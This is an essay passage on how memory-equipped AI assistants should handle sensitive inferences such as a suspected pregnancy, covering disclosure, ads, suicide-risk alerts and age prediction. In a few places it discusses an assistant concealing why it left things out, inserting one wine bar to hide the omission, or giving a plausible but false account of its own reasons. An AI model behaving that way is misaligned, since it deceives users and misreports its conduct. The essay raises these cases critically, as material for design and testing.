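A drawback of the limit is that the woman may never have opened the privacy settings, so the assistant would withhold help she might have welcomed. The loss is small for a weekend itinerary, because the assistant can recover most of it by asking the neutral question, but it could be much greater in an emergency.

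### If she asks why

Suppose the assistant leaves out the wine tasting without saying so, and the woman asks why the plan has no wine bars. "I wanted the weekend to be relaxing" would be a lie if the real reason was the suspected pregnancy. "I left out alcohol" would be true but wouldn't explain why. An honest assistant would say that her earlier questions had led it to allow for a possible pregnancy, and offer to plan the weekend without that assumption.

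OpenAI's rule requires GPT to answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately. Cornelißen suggests checking whether the rule works by asking the model why it personalized an answer. If the rule works, an assistant that silently uses an inference will still disclose it when somebody asks. Developers could therefore let an assistant silently use only inferences that it could explain without the explanation itself being a breach. For example, it could silently use a preference for short answers, but not a pregnancy the user hasn't disclosed.

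Silence isn't always deceptive. A travel agent can leave out a noisy hotel without listing every reason. But it would be deceptive to add one wine bar so that the woman won't notice the others are missing, much as Target reportedly put lawn mowers beside its ads for diapers.

To answer honestly, the assistant must also know its own reasons. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines how models fabricate user profiles when they personalize answers, in tasks such as recommending a weekend itinerary. According to its subtitle, self-monitoring misleads. A model might similarly give a plausible but false explanation of why it left out the wine bars.

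The product can help by recording which memories it gave the model. One user interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* said that showing why the assistant had used a memory was "necessary" to reduce the anxiety of dealing with a black box. But a record of what the model received doesn't show what changed its answer, so sometimes the most accurate explanation will be, "I could see your earlier questions, and they may have affected this plan."

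A rule forbidding the assistant to mention a suspected pregnancy wouldn't stop it from using the suspicion. The questions about folic acid would still be in its input, so it might still drop the wine tasting, and the woman would be less likely to learn why. If she asked, the assistant would have to break either this rule or the one about honest answers.

A rule against using the inference works better if the product doesn't show the model her earlier chats when it handles a travel request. The product can't do this if she asked about folic acid ten minutes ago in the same conversation. Developers can still test whether the model uses the inference without saying so, by comparing how often alcohol appears in itineraries requested after questions about folic acid and after questions about gardening. They can test for political slant in a similar way.

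Silent use is more troubling when it serves someone other than the user. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced ads in its assistant based on the context of conversations. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. But an ad for prenatal vitamins beside the itinerary would reveal the inference even if the answer was careful, so the company needs to apply the same limit to ads and answers.

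### When the user's welcome is not the only test

Someone who is planning suicide may not want an assistant to notice, but most people would want it to say something. The potential benefit is so large that the harm from the breach hardly matters. If a correct response has a value of 200, a mistaken one −5 and the breach −12, the assistant should speak once it is about 8% confident. It should also be direct, as clinicians are when they ask people about suicidal thoughts. Research hasn't found that asking gives them the idea.

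This argument supports speaking to the person, but not necessarily telling anyone else. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a detector found 90% of such users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would flag 135 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten alerts would be mistaken.

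A company should have much stronger evidence, and see a more immediate danger, before it contacts anyone else about a user than before it shows her a few kind sentences. Kind sentences shown to the wrong person do little damage, but an unnecessary call to her parents or the police could do a lot. Even a correct alert may reach someone who puts her in more danger, as critics of Samaritans Radar feared. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that trained staff would review possible cases before notifying a parent. Review can catch some false alarms, but it also means that strangers read the conversation.

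Children are a harder case because the inference is about who they are, and many would prefer it to be wrong. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimated whether a user was under 18 from signals such as their stated age, the age of the account and the times they were usually active. If the estimate was uncertain, the system applied the more protective teenage settings. Adults could lift these by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

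Horvitz's reasoning implies that a system should apply the teenage settings in doubtful cases if treating a child as an adult is worse than treating an adult as a child. If the first mistake is four times as bad, the system should apply those settings whenever the chance that someone is a child exceeds 20%. But among people at that threshold, four out of five would be adults.

Critics object that those adults must then hand over a picture of their face or an identity document to correct a guess they never asked for. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that age checks threaten privacy and anonymity. Uploaded IDs can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord reported that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' photos of government IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age.

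A setting that any 13-year-old could switch off by claiming to be 30 would protect very few children, so these objections don't show that companies should ignore signs that a user is a child. But the objections do support limits on the exception. The company should estimate only whether someone is a minor, use the estimate only to protect her, and keep it away from advertisers. It should tell her when the teenage settings are on, because otherwise an adult mistaken for a minor may notice only that her answers have become worse. And it should delete any proof of age she submits as soon as it has checked it.

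The suspected pregnancy doesn't justify a similar exception. An assistant can give general advice about alcohol or raw shellfish to anyone who might need it, and it can ask the neutral question. A warning that names the pregnancy would add too little protection to justify the breach.

### Who should decide what

OpenAI's Model Spec settles whose instructions take priority, but memory also needs rules that don't depend on the model's judgment.

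Product settings should control what the system stores, which memories reach the model for a given task, and who else receives them. A model can't reliably disregard a memory already in its input. If the woman hasn't allowed the assistant to use health information for travel, the product should withhold that information from the model when she asks about travel. The product itself should also keep the record of permissions, list the memories used and apply the protections for children.

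The model should decide matters that depend on the conversation, such as whether a permitted memory would improve the answer, how to phrase it, and whether this is a good moment to use it. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* liked memory least when the instructions pushed the model to use it wherever it could, so a model that is allowed to use a fact shouldn't be required to. The model also has to recognize signs of danger that the settings don't cover, and to answer honestly when someone asks what it used.

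Users should decide which sensitive subjects the assistant may remember and what it may use them for. LookOut let people set their own thresholds for when it should ask and when it should act. Few people could rate how bad an unwanted mention of a pregnancy would be on a scale of 1 to 12, but people could choose whether the assistant may use health information for travel always, never or only when they bring it up.

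Users should also be able to give permission for a single task. If the woman answers the neutral question with "I'm pregnant, but nobody knows yet", the assistant should plan the weekend around it, leave it out of the version she sends to her friends, and not save it unless she asks.
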